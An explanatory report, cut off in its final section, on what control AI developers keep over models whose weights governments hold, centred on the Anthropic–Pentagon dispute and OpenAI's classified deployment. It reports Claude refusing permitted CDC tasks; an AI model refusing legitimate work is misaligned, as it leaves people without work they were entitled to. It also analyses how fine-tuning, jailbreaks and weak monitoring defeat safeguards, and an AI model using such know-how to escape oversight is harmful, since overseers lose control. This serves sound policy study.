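# What control an AI developer keeps once a government holds its model weights

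## Model weights and the ways governments receive them

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google sets them during training, when computers adjust billions of numbers in small steps until the model predicts text well. Most customers never receive the large file that stores the weights. They send questions to a server and read the answers. Armed forces and intelligence agencies often can't do this because secret material may not leave their closed networks. Since 2024, the US government has brought leading commercial models inside those networks. An agency using such a model, a cloud company that rents computing to it, or a prime contractor may then hold a copy of the weights. A prime contractor contracts directly with the government and may bring in an AI developer as its supplier.

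### Why a copy runs without its maker

A language model works through text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Write θ for the whole set of weights. The model is then a function that takes the text so far and gives a probability for every possible next token:

p(next token | text so far; θ)

The computer turns the text into numbers and combines them with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition to get probabilities for the next token. It picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. None of these steps requires the developer, so anyone who has the weights, enough suitable chips and the program that sets the order of operations can run the model on computers with no outside connection.

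The fullest public account of what this means for a government's copy comes from a lawsuit by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It sued the US Department of Defense, which the government has called the Department of War since September 2025, after the department excluded it as a supplier. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a Claude model on the department's systems does not change on its own, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. Anthropic also cannot patch it like ordinary software and has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one. These facts come from Anthropic's own declarations, but the government offered no evidence against them, even though its case for the exclusion had assumed the opposite.

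A holder can also change the model. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data, and in its simplest form each step is

θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ)

where L measures how far the model's answers fall from the ones in the new data, ∇L is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and η is a small step size. The calculation starts from θ itself. A customer who only exchanges text with a server cannot carry it out, unless the developer offers to do so on the customer's behalf. A holder with the hardware and the skill can, and the new data may teach the model military vocabulary or teach it to stop declining certain requests.

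### Protections inside the weights, around them and on paper

Safety training makes a model decline, or handle carefully, requests that its developer considers harmful. Its effect is stored entirely in the weights, so it is present in every copy and works without a network connection. Fine-tuning can alter this effect because it changes the weights.

A model's safety stack is the software that runs around it, including classifiers, filters and monitoring, and it is separate from the weights. Classifiers are programs that score prompts or answers for signs of misuse. If the developer hands over only the weights, the copy runs without this software, and if it hands over both, whoever administers the machine controls the software. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers,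 has much more limited safeguards. The US District Court for the Northern District of California describes a monitor that records a risk score for prompts but cannot intervene, and Anthropic has no access to the scores.

A usage policy is the developer's written rules on what a customer may use the model for. In January 2026, the policy that Anthropic's partners had accepted for Pentagon work allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These prohibitions were contractual promises, and nothing in the model or the machine enforced them. The Pentagon wanted to replace them with an any-lawful-use term, which would let it use the model for any purpose the law allows, and the dispute led to Anthropic's exclusion.

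Developers combine these protections because each one fails fairly often. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites tests in which sophisticated attackers got past models' safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. A delivery without the safety stack therefore relies on safety training more than developers themselves think is justified.

### Five delivery forms

A delivery form is the arrangement by which an agency gets a model. The forms below run from the strongest developer presence to none.

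The developer keeps control of the weights when the model runs on servers it operates, whether it owns or rents them. The agency sends its prompts to the developer, which can filter them, swap the model or close the account. Ordinary commercial customers buy AI this way, and civilian agencies probably do too, though a confirmed case is hard to find. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the general commercial version of Claude in 2025, and the model refused some of its prompts. Anthropic fixed the problem with "third-party partners", so a cloud company or reseller may have stood between Anthropic and the agency. When President Trump ordered agencies to drop Claude in February 2026, the leadership of the Department of Homeland Security called for firewall blocks to keep staff away from Anthropic's tools. Because a firewall stops traffic to machines outside one's own network,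 this suggests that the weights were outside the department's network, but it doesn't show whose machines they were on.

Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle also build data centers for classified work, separate from the public internet, where a model can run without the agency's data leaving the secure environment. OpenAI's February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon covers a deployment of this kind. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a cloud-only deployment in which OpenAI runs the safety stack and updates its classifiers, and OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside government staff. OpenAI does not name the cloud or make clear who holds the weights, and outsiders can check only part of its description. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, which draws on more than 400 pages of contract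 papers obtained through a lawsuit, confirms that OpenAI engineers are embedded, but the government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of the papers.

Developers keep more control in some cloud deployments than in others. Cloud providers have also handled Claude for the Pentagon, testing each new model with the department before anyone could use it in operations, and Anthropic could not see or change anything there. The two cases differ in who runs the software around the model.

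When a government agency uses a model through a prime contractor's platform, the developer may have its contract and everyday contacts with the contractor rather than the agency. Claude reached military users through Palantir, a data-analysis firm whose software the armed forces use widely. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) also described AI models embedded in existing defense platforms, including Palantir's Maven Smart System. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* reports a senior official's claim that, after the US operation to capture Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, an Anthropic executive had to ask a Palantir executive whether Claude had played a part. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with partners. The public record does not make clear whether Palantir held the weights itself or used a copy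 in a cloud company's data center.

The best-documented copy of model weights on government-owned machines is at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026), in a passage quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, reports that an OpenAI representative arrived there in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases. The briefcases held the weights of o3, then one of the company's leading models. By August the model was running on Venado, a supercomputer with 2,560 of NVIDIA's Grace Hopper chips, which the laboratory had moved to a classified network earlier that year (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Researchers at two other nuclear laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, share the machine. A private contractor, Triad National Security, manages Los Alamos for the Department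 of Energy. In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, OpenAI promised a selective review of use cases and advice from researchers with security clearances. Such a review works only as long as the laboratory lets the reviewers in and tells them what it is doing.

France has made a similar arrangement for its whole defense ministry. A three-year framework agreement with Mistral AI, a French developer, covers the armed forces and affiliated bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission. Mistral said its products would run "on France's own infrastructure" and that it would fine-tune models on defense data, according to The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026), a Reuters report. So Mistral gives up the hosting but still does the later training, at least for now. Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across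 Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making* mentions private cloud as well as on-premises options, so a hosting company may hold some copies. The French case shows that a state can ask for this arrangement even when the supplier is domestic and friendly and the two have no dispute over usage terms.

A developer keeps the least control over weights it publishes openly. Anyone can download them from the internet, and an agency can run the model without the developer ever knowing. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) states that developers cannot recall such models, and that users can get around the built-in safeguards through fine-tuning or through jailbreaking, which means writing prompts to defeat them. The developer's only remaining control is the license, which sets terms of use but cannot technically prevent anyone from breaking them. The best-known American example is Llama, a family of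 models from Facebook's parent company, Meta. In November 2024, Meta announced that US national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama, lifting a prohibition on military use in its own policy. The announcement gave permission to agencies that could already have downloaded the weights.

More than half of the commercially available foundation models (large general-purpose models) in 2025 had open weights, according to *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*, an OECD analysis. The *International AI Safety Report* put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. An agency that finds a developer's conditions unacceptable can therefore instead use a somewhat less capable open-weight model with almost no conditions attached.

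A developer that serves a model from its own machines can limit and monitor what customers do with it, preserve its safety training, and retire it. It also never has to get a copy back from a customer. Which of these powers the developer keeps under other forms of delivery depends partly on technology, and almost entirely so for published weights. For the forms in between, much depends on what the contract provides, whether a court would enforce it, and how badly the holder needs the developer's next model.

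### US defense arrangements from 2024 to 2026

Most of the evidence on this question comes from a short run of American contracts:

- 2024: US intelligence and defense agencies begin to use Claude.
- November 2024: Meta permits US national security use of Llama.
- March 2025: the Pentagon begins to use Claude Gov, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners.
- July 14, 2025: the Pentagon announces agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the maker of the Grok models, to build prototypes. Each has a ceiling of $200 million.
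- December 2025: the Pentagon launches GenAI.mil, a portal for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, with Google's Gemini as its first model.
- February 27, 2026: OpenAI amends its 2025 agreement to cover classified networks. On the same day President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gives the Pentagon six months to phase it out.
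- May 1, 2026: the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announces deals with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle for "lawful operational use". SpaceX by now includes xAI, as Senator Warren's office's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) points out.
- August 31, 2026: ChatGPT and Grok join Gemini on GenAI.mil. According to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, all three have clearance for sensitive but unclassified data.
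- September 10, 2026: Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, puts the share of classified work that has moved off Claude at about 90%.

The public cannot tell who physically holds the weights for most of these entries. The May announcement commits the eight companies only to "provide resources" for deployment on two tiers of classified network. Oracle (2026) refers to classified cloud networks in its press release, which suggests that its agreement uses the cloud form. Vincent (2026) notes in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that deployment methods differ between Pentagon workspaces, so a single contract may cover several delivery forms.

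It is also uncertain how much of Claude the department has removed. Michael told reporters that the work on Palantir's systems had moved months earlier and that the rest would follow by the end of September. Michael also wrote the memorandum that justified Anthropic's exclusion, and had an interest in showing that the department could manage without the company. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) said in late October that the military was still struggling to remove Claude from critical systems, but the reports it links for this are from March. Michael's figure is more recent, and there seems to have been no official confirmation since then that the last 10% has moved. The courts have split over the exclusion itself. The district court struck down one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk in August 2026, and a federal appeals court upheld a parallel one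 in September.

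## The separate powers that make up control of a deployed model

When the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, it argued that the company could still control Claude after handing it over. The company's denial is in Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), which it filed with a federal appeals court in April. But it had also trained Claude to decline certain requests, and that training goes wherever the weights go. Whether this counts as control depends on which power one has in mind. A developer can have five:

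- Limiting uses is deciding which tasks the customer may give the model. A developer can do this with a contract or with software that blocks requests.
- Seeing uses is finding out what people ask the model and what it answers.
- Fixing behavior is setting how the model responds to a request and keeping anyone else from changing it. "Fixing" here means holding in place, not repairing.
- Stopping the model is making it unavailable to a customer that wants to go on using it.
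- Recovering the copy is getting the weights back, or making sure that the holder has deleted them everywhere.

### How the powers come apart

Limiting a model's uses and setting its behavior are easy to confuse because either can stop the model from doing a task. A use limit concerns the purpose of the work, while a trained refusal responds to the text of the prompt. When Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, it blocked a use that Anthropic was happy to allow. A model can also help with a use that the contract prohibits. If an analyst pasted in a table of names and places and asked for a summary, a model would probably write one whether the table came from a foreign battlefield or from prohibited surveillance of Americans, because the two prompts could look the same.

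The refusals also happened without anyone at Anthropic watching. The company had trained the model before the agency wrote its prompts, and it stepped in only when it "became aware of the issue", according to a declaration quoted by the US District Court for the Northern District of California. So a developer can set a model's behavior without seeing how it is used.

A developer might also see misuse and be unable to stop it. If an agency ran a model on its own machines and sent the developer a full log every week, the developer could read about a prohibited use in detail. It could then complain, sue or refuse to sell the agency another model, but the agency could keep running the one it had. Anthropic came somewhat close to this position when one of its executives raised the use of Claude in a military operation with a Pentagon software supplier. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief,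 held the comment against Anthropic but did not identify anything the company had done to stop the use. Unlike the developer in the example, Anthropic also had little information about the operation, since it had to ask.

By contrast, a developer that runs the model on its own servers and has promised not to read or store a customer's prompts can close the account at any time without knowing what the customer was doing.

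The power to stop a model is separate from the power to recover it. A developer might give an agency the weights with a program that needs a new key every month. If the developer withholds the key, the program stops, but the weights stay on the agency's disks, and unless the developer has encrypted them well, a skilled agency could write another program to run them. A contract might instead require the agency to return its disks after two years. The developer would then recover the weights, assuming the agency had made no other copies, but couldn't have stopped the model before then.

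A power that the developer loses usually passes to someone else. On February 27, 2026, the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other federal agencies, told those agencies that its USAi platform would immediately suspend all Anthropic models. Because it ran the platform, the agency could cut off Claude within hours, against the wishes of its developer.

### Legal rights and practical abilities

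A developer may hold any of these powers as a legal right, a practical ability, or both. A right lets it object and expect the contract or the law to support it, while an ability lets it act without waiting for a court or the customer's consent. The usage policy for Claude Gov gave Anthropic a right to limit uses but no ability to do so. A developer that hosts a model itself under an any-lawful-use term can have the ability without the right. It could switch off the service during an operation it disliked, but it would probably breach its contract if the operation was lawful.

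Some of the developer's abilities depend on the government's permission. An engineer with a security clearance and an account on a classified network may be able to read logs or replace software there, until the government withdraws either one. This access is good enough for everyday work, but the government can take it away in a serious dispute, when the developer would most want it.

Michael and Anthropic disagree about a meeting on December 4, 2025, where they discussed a power of this sort. According to Michael's declaration, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines, the uses it would not allow. Michael's earlier memorandum had described this as an approval role in operational decisions. Anthropic denied wanting any such role and proposed contract language that disclaimed it. Even if Michael's version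 is right, the right Anthropic was asking for would not have given it any new ability. An officer who went ahead without calling would have broken a promise, but Anthropic would not have known, and Claude would have answered or refused as its training led it to.

### Claude Gov, power by power

Claude has probably been on classified networks longer than any comparable model. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that Anthropic claimed in June 2024 to be the first company to deploy frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, on the government's classified networks. Anthropic's arrangement for Claude Gov is also the only one that the two sides have argued over in court in any technical detail. The department or a prime contractor holds the relevant copy, possibly in a cloud company's data center.

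Anthropic could limit uses only by contract. The company says it has never offered a customer a model without a usage policy, so it evidently values the right to set limits even where it can't enforce them.

Anthropic learns how its model is used only from what the department and its contractors choose to tell it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot view the department's prompts, and Anthropic added that it cannot operate or read any classifiers or probes (small programs that look for warning signs in a model's internal calculations) on the deployed system. The risk scores from Claude Gov's monitor could help the department police its own staff if somebody there reads them, but whether anybody does is not public. Anthropic has no access to the scores, so the monitor is of no use to it.

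Anthropic had much more power over behavior, but only before delivery. When the cloud providers and the department test a new version, they give it prompts that imitate the intended work and compare its answers with a baseline and with people's answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests and only responds to feedback and requests. The department can therefore reject a version whose behavior it dislikes, but it chooses among models that Anthropic has shaped. After approval, Anthropic can influence behavior through any replacements it supplies later.

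What the company did beforehand continues to matter, though. Restrictions that Anthropic built into Claude have stopped it more than once from doing tasks that government users requested, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). This is good evidence that a developer's training can outlast its access. It is weaker evidence about Claude Gov in particular, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the best-documented refusals happened, was using the commercial version. The appeals court gave these built-in restrictions more weight than the district court did and reached the opposite result, and the full D.C. Circuit had not decided by November 20 whether to rehear the case, according to Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

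Both Anthropic and the district court describe the deployed model as static, but that doesn't rule out the holder changing it. It is not public whether the department or a contractor has the permission or the tools to fine-tune Claude Gov.

Michael wrote in March that Anthropic might disable its technology in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic told the appeals court that there is "no back door or remote kill switch" and that its staff cannot log into a department system to disable Claude. In a later declaration to that court, Michael listed ways Anthropic could still affect its models after delivery. One seems to be through Anthropic engineers with security clearances who work on the department's systems. Anthropic answered that only the department could give engineers this access, and that they would work under its oversight. That answer is persuasive about the company's own power.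 A disloyal engineer could perhaps do damage, as any contractor's employee with access could, but Anthropic could not openly order its engineers to shut Claude down and expect the department to let them. By the time the two sides argued for summary judgment in California, the government had fallen back on arguing that some future version might contain hidden flaws.

Anthropic had no apparent way of recovering the copy. On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer told the department's offices to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had repeatedly offered to help with a removal, but those offers gave the company no control over it, and nothing public suggests that Anthropic can check whether any copies remain.

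Anthropic had a strong interest in appearing powerless, since the case against it depended on its having power. There are still good reasons to believe its account. The government controls the machines and had every incentive to contradict Anthropic. The government's lawyers also relied on the main witness statement, by Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, to describe how the department tests models. But Anthropic limited its claim to "existing arrangements", and another contract could give a developer more access.

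### OpenAI's agreement, power by power

OpenAI had the opposite incentive, to show that it had kept a great deal of control. It published its account on February 28, 2026, the day after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, while defending a deal that the public had begun to criticize. It has published only excerpts of the contract, and no opponent has tested its account in court.

OpenAI says it has both the right and the ability to limit how its models are used. It names three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The contract covers these to varying degrees. OpenAI says it also keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, so a classifier could block a prompt that looked like domestic surveillance. But the contract lets the department use the system for all lawful purposes. If a classifier blocked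 a lawful task that a commander needed, the department would presumably ask OpenAI to loosen it, and the published excerpts don't show whether OpenAI could refuse.

It is harder to tell how much OpenAI can see. The classifiers examine prompts, as software in Claude Gov also does, but how much OpenAI sees depends on who gets the results. OpenAI does not explain whether its staff can read flagged prompts or whether any record of them leaves the classified network.

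On model behavior, OpenAI promises that it is not giving the Pentagon models without safety training or with their "guardrails off". The Pentagon had asked for a tool with "minimal refusal rates", according to records obtained by The Intercept and described in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026). Both can be true, because a model can have safety training and still refuse very little. The request also doesn't prove what OpenAI delivered. Whether OpenAI can keep the training intact depends on who holds the weights, which the company has not made clear.

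OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government violated the terms, which gives it a right to stop the model in that case. Its ability to do so depends on how the system is built. If every prompt has to pass through software that OpenAI operates, the company could halt the service by turning that software off. If a cloud company or the department administers the machines, whoever does so might be able to run the model without the safety stack. Even a developer able to stop the model might hesitate to do so after February 27, when President Trump threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it was unhelpful while agencies phased out its products.

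The cloud-only design should also make copies of the weights easier to account for, because fewer places would hold them. OpenAI says it is not putting models on edge devices, which are computers in the field, such as those aboard a vehicle or drone. What happens to the weights when the contract ends is not public.

### Whether OpenAI can verify its limits independently

OpenAI's boldest claim is that its architecture lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, in part by running and updating classifiers. If true, this would be a large improvement on Claude Gov, where Anthropic had to trust the department. One can test the claim by asking what OpenAI would need to know to verify this.

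OpenAI's contract with the department, as amended on March 2, rules out intentional surveillance of Americans, including with personal data that the government has bought commercially. Suppose an analyst gives the model a list of phone locations and asks which phones met regularly. The classifier receives numbers and coordinates. To judge the request, OpenAI would have to know whose phones these are, where the data came from and what the analyst means to do with the answer. That information may be in other databases or known only to the analyst. Classifiers could catch careless or blatant misuse, such as a request to profile a named American protester, but they would often miss misuse whose purpose doesn't appear in the prompt.

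The amendment also raises a problem of verification. According to OpenAI, the department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the services without a new agreement. To check this, OpenAI would need to know who is behind each account, and it would still miss an analyst in another office who passed answers to those agencies.

OpenAI relies on cloud-only deployment to keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons, arguing that such a weapon would need a model on an edge device. The D.C. Circuit described the worrying case as a model that identifies a target on its own, determines that the conditions for an attack are met and launches the strike. A model in a data center could take each of these steps over a network link, as long as the link held and was fast enough. Because an enemy can jam communications, cloud hosting makes many autonomous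 weapons impractical, but it doesn't exclude them all. To verify that its model isn't used in such weapons, OpenAI would have to see which systems receive the model's output and whether a person approves each attack, and the prompts may not show either.

OpenAI would also need the government's permission to check how its model is used. Its plan relies on engineers and safety researchers with security clearances, which the government grants. The Pentagon's vetting agency took 18 months to clear Anthropic's facilities and staff for top secret work. Even people with clearances can see a file only if the government accepts their reason for needing it. Someone who found a violation might be unable to describe it to colleagues who lack clearances, possibly including the executives who would decide whether to end the contract. OpenAI says its researchers will be "in the loop", but doesn't say whether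 they can examine prompts at will or only give advice when asked.

Updates to the classifiers may also need approval. A separate arrangement for unclassified work gives some idea of how long approval can take. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced a custom version of ChatGPT for the Pentagon's portal on February 9. The department approved it on August 31 after months of security testing, according to Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. A classifier update is a much smaller change than a new product and might be approved in days. But if the department has to approve each one, it could delay an update it didn't want.

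Contract papers obtained by The Intercept show the presence of OpenAI's engineers, but outsiders have confirmed little else of this. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* attributes its description of the safeguards to OpenAI's own statements. Amodei dismissed the safety layer as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, but he was writing as a rival on the day Anthropic lost its Pentagon business. The passages of the memo that the US District Court for the Northern District of California cites give no technical evidence. Nobody outside OpenAI and the government seems to have established whether the classifiers run on the classified network, who reads their results, or whether they have ever blocked anything.

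OpenAI probably has a better view than Anthropic had, if the system works as OpenAI describes. But the checks aren't independent, because they need the customer's clearances, networks and cooperation. They could catch mistakes and misuse by individual users, but they offer much less protection against a department that has decided to cross a limit and doesn't want OpenAI to know.

### The five powers under each delivery form

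The table shows which powers a developer keeps under each form of delivery. The row for classified clouds is based on OpenAI's own description, the row for prime contractors on the court record on Claude Gov, and the row for government-owned machines on the o3 copy at Los Alamos. "Not public" means that the answer is not clear from any available document or report.

| Delivery form | Limiting uses | Seeing uses | Fixing behavior | Stopping the model | Recovering the copy |
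|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own servers | Contract and filters | Yes, unless it has promised not to look | Yes, at any time | Yes, though the contract may forbid it | Not needed, since no copy leaves |
| Classified cloud (OpenAI) | Contract and, by its own account, classifiers | Classifiers examine prompts; who reads the results is not public | Safety training before deployment; who could change the weights is not public | Right to end the contract after a violation; technical ability not public | Not public |
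| Prime contractor's platform (Claude Gov) | Contract only | No | Before delivery only; whether the holder can retrain the model is not public | No | No known ability; any contractual right is not public |
| Government-owned machines (Los Alamos) | Selective review of use cases, if the laboratory cooperates | Not public beyond that review | Before delivery; later changes not public | Not public | Not public |
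| Published weights | License only | No | Before release only; anyone can retrain a copy | No | No |

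## Usage policies that the developer cannot enforce by technical means

When a developer can neither see nor block what a customer does, its usage policy is only a promise by whoever agreed to it. For Claude Gov, that was often a prime contractor. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon's "platform partners" had agreed to the policy, and according to Michael's memorandum, the terms were in Anthropic's contract "with our Prime contractor". Anthropic told the appeals court that the department itself had used Claude subject to the policy. Both accounts can be right if the contractors passed the limits on to the department, but it isn't clear that they did so in terms that bind it.

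If only the contractor had promised to follow the usage policy and an intelligence office used Claude for a prohibited purpose, Anthropic would have to complain to the contractor, which might have known nothing about the use and might have had no authority over the office. Anthropic would also first have to find out about the violation. The Intercept reports that when Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used the company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he replied that he did not know.

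### The dispute up to February 27, 2026

The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's usage limits for some time. The company's addendum for government customers loosened its commercial policy but kept bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic says the Pentagon did not object and went on to expand its use of Claude. The limits caused more friction in civilian law enforcement. According to The Decoder, Anthropic turned down requests from contractors working with federal police agencies, and two senior officials complained that its policy never defined "domestic surveillance" and so left the company free to apply the term selectively.

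The Pentagon changed its position in September 2025, when the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil. It now wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two bans.

In early December, Michael asked Amodei whether Anthropic would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could stop them. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports conflicting accounts of the answer. People familiar with the administration said Amodei told the Pentagon to check with Anthropic during the attack. An Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false", and people familiar with the company's view said it had offered an exception for missile defense. The exchange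 probably took place at the December 4 meeting described in Michael's court declaration, which mentions the call but not the missiles.

Both accounts may be partly true. Anthropic could have offered to write missile defense into the contract and still expected a call about emergencies that nobody had foreseen. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any say in operations beyond the usage policy. Still, Michael had a practical point, because if a ban has no workable procedure for exceptions, an officer in an emergency may have to choose between obeying it and stopping an attack.

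On January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026) turned its negotiating position into general policy. In a memorandum on AI strategy, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the department's acquisition chief 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract through which it buys AI services. According to Defense One (2026), a use of AI would then only have to meet the legal standard that applies to force in general, with no higher standard for machines. Hegseth justified the policy by describing military AI as a race in which the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning that models may not behave as their makers intend.

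Because the order covered every contract for AI services, it also applied to prime contractors. A contractor that had promised Anthropic to rule out two uses could not also keep a promise to allow the department every lawful use.

Amodei and Michael argued over the bans by email. On January 15, Amodei wrote that Anthropic based its proposals on its knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and was not second-guessing the military's expertise. The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) quotes Michael as saying that the guardrails were "just not workable" and that the Pentagon drew no distinction between defensive and offensive weapons. Amodei objected that US law permits some domestic surveillance, so a promise to stay within the law would not replace Anthropic's ban.

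Anthropic's question to Palantir about the Maduro raid worsened its dispute with the Pentagon. Albergotti reports that a senior Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and told the Pentagon, though Anthropic denies having expressed concern. The court papers describe what seems to be the same exchange without naming the operation, and they don't show whether the Anthropic executive doubted Claude's abilities, the operation's legality or something else. Before the exclusion, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use, and Michael's memorandum called it "clearly permitted" under the terms. So the question alone alarmed the Pentagon, even though neither side thinks anyone broke the policy.

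Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to an account that the government does not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the department would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense, to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the department would be treating Claude as too dangerous to use under the first and as indispensable under the second.

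Amodei publicly refused on February 26. He accepted that the department makes military decisions and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, but that it could not "in good conscience" agree. The next day, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman sided with Anthropic in a television interview, and lawmakers of both parties raised concerns about the Pentagon's approach, according to OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026). At 3:47 p.m., before the deadline, President Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic. Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation a little over an hour later.

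Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that, to the best of its knowledge, its two exceptions had not affected a single government mission. It had limited grounds for this claim because it could not see the missions.

### How the three developers worded their limits

A contract can address an unwanted use in several ways. A ban obliges the customer to avoid the use even if the law allows it. A statement of intent, such as that a model "should not be used for" a purpose, expresses an expectation and may create no duty. A reference to existing law obliges the customer to follow rules that already bind the customer. A disclaimer of any veto states that the developer has no right to approve or stop the customer's decisions.

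The table compares the limits that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are known or reported to have agreed to. Google's limits come from a spokesperson's statement and may not match its contract.

| Terms | General permission | Surveillance | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January 2026 | A range of uses, including foreign intelligence analysis | Ban on mass surveillance of Americans | Ban on lethal autonomous warfare |
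| OpenAI, February 28 | "All lawful purposes" | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information", as consistent with named laws | No independent direction of weapons where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control" |
| OpenAI, March 2 addition | Unchanged | No intentional "domestic surveillance", including with "commercially acquired" personal data | Unchanged |
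| Google, spring 2026 | Reportedly "any lawful government purpose" | "Should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance | "Should not be used for" autonomous weaponry "without appropriate human oversight" |

Anthropic describes its terms in more than one way. In its appeal brief, it wrote that the policy "broadly prohibited" the two uses. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), it wrote that the policy had always conveyed the company's "view" that Claude "should not be used" for them, which sounds more like a statement of intent. The district court read the terms as a prohibition. It is also unclear where the weapons ban begins. During the talks, Anthropic entered a $100 million Pentagon contest for voice-controlled, autonomous drone swarms, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). Turning an officer's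 spoken order into flight commands may be compatible with a ban on lethal autonomous warfare if people still choose the targets.

OpenAI's weapons clause applies only where law, regulation or department policy already requires human control. The main policy is a Pentagon directive that calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. If the directive allows a weapon to select and attack targets without a person's approval, OpenAI's clause allows it too.

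The department could also rewrite its directive. OpenAI answers that its contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published text only partly supports this. A sentence about testing cites the directive by its January 2023 date, but the sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" with no date. OpenAI's reading might still prevail, especially if unpublished parts of the contract support it.

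The March addition closed a gap in the original surveillance clause. That clause covered only "private information", which would have left out location, browsing and financial data bought from brokers, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal*. The two sides had not formally signed the new language when Axios saw it. An OpenAI spokesperson later told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflects the company's red lines.

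Much less is certain about Google. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* traces the phrase "any lawful government purpose" to one anonymous source who spoke to The Information. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* cites a source who confirmed "all lawful use", and also quotes the spokesperson's statement and a critic inside the company. Alex Turner, a scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that Google "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". His comment suggests that the agreement contains or amounts to a disclaimer, but it's unclear whether he had seen the contract. Google also reportedly agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. The Intercept found no oversight section in Google's released papers, but this is weak evidence because the government had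 not yet released the papers for Google's classified work.

### Purchased data about Americans under each clause

Suppose a Pentagon office buys a year of location records for several million American phones from a data broker. It asks a model to find every phone that was at three political rallies and work out where each owner lives. The department's lawyers have concluded that the purchase and the search are legal.

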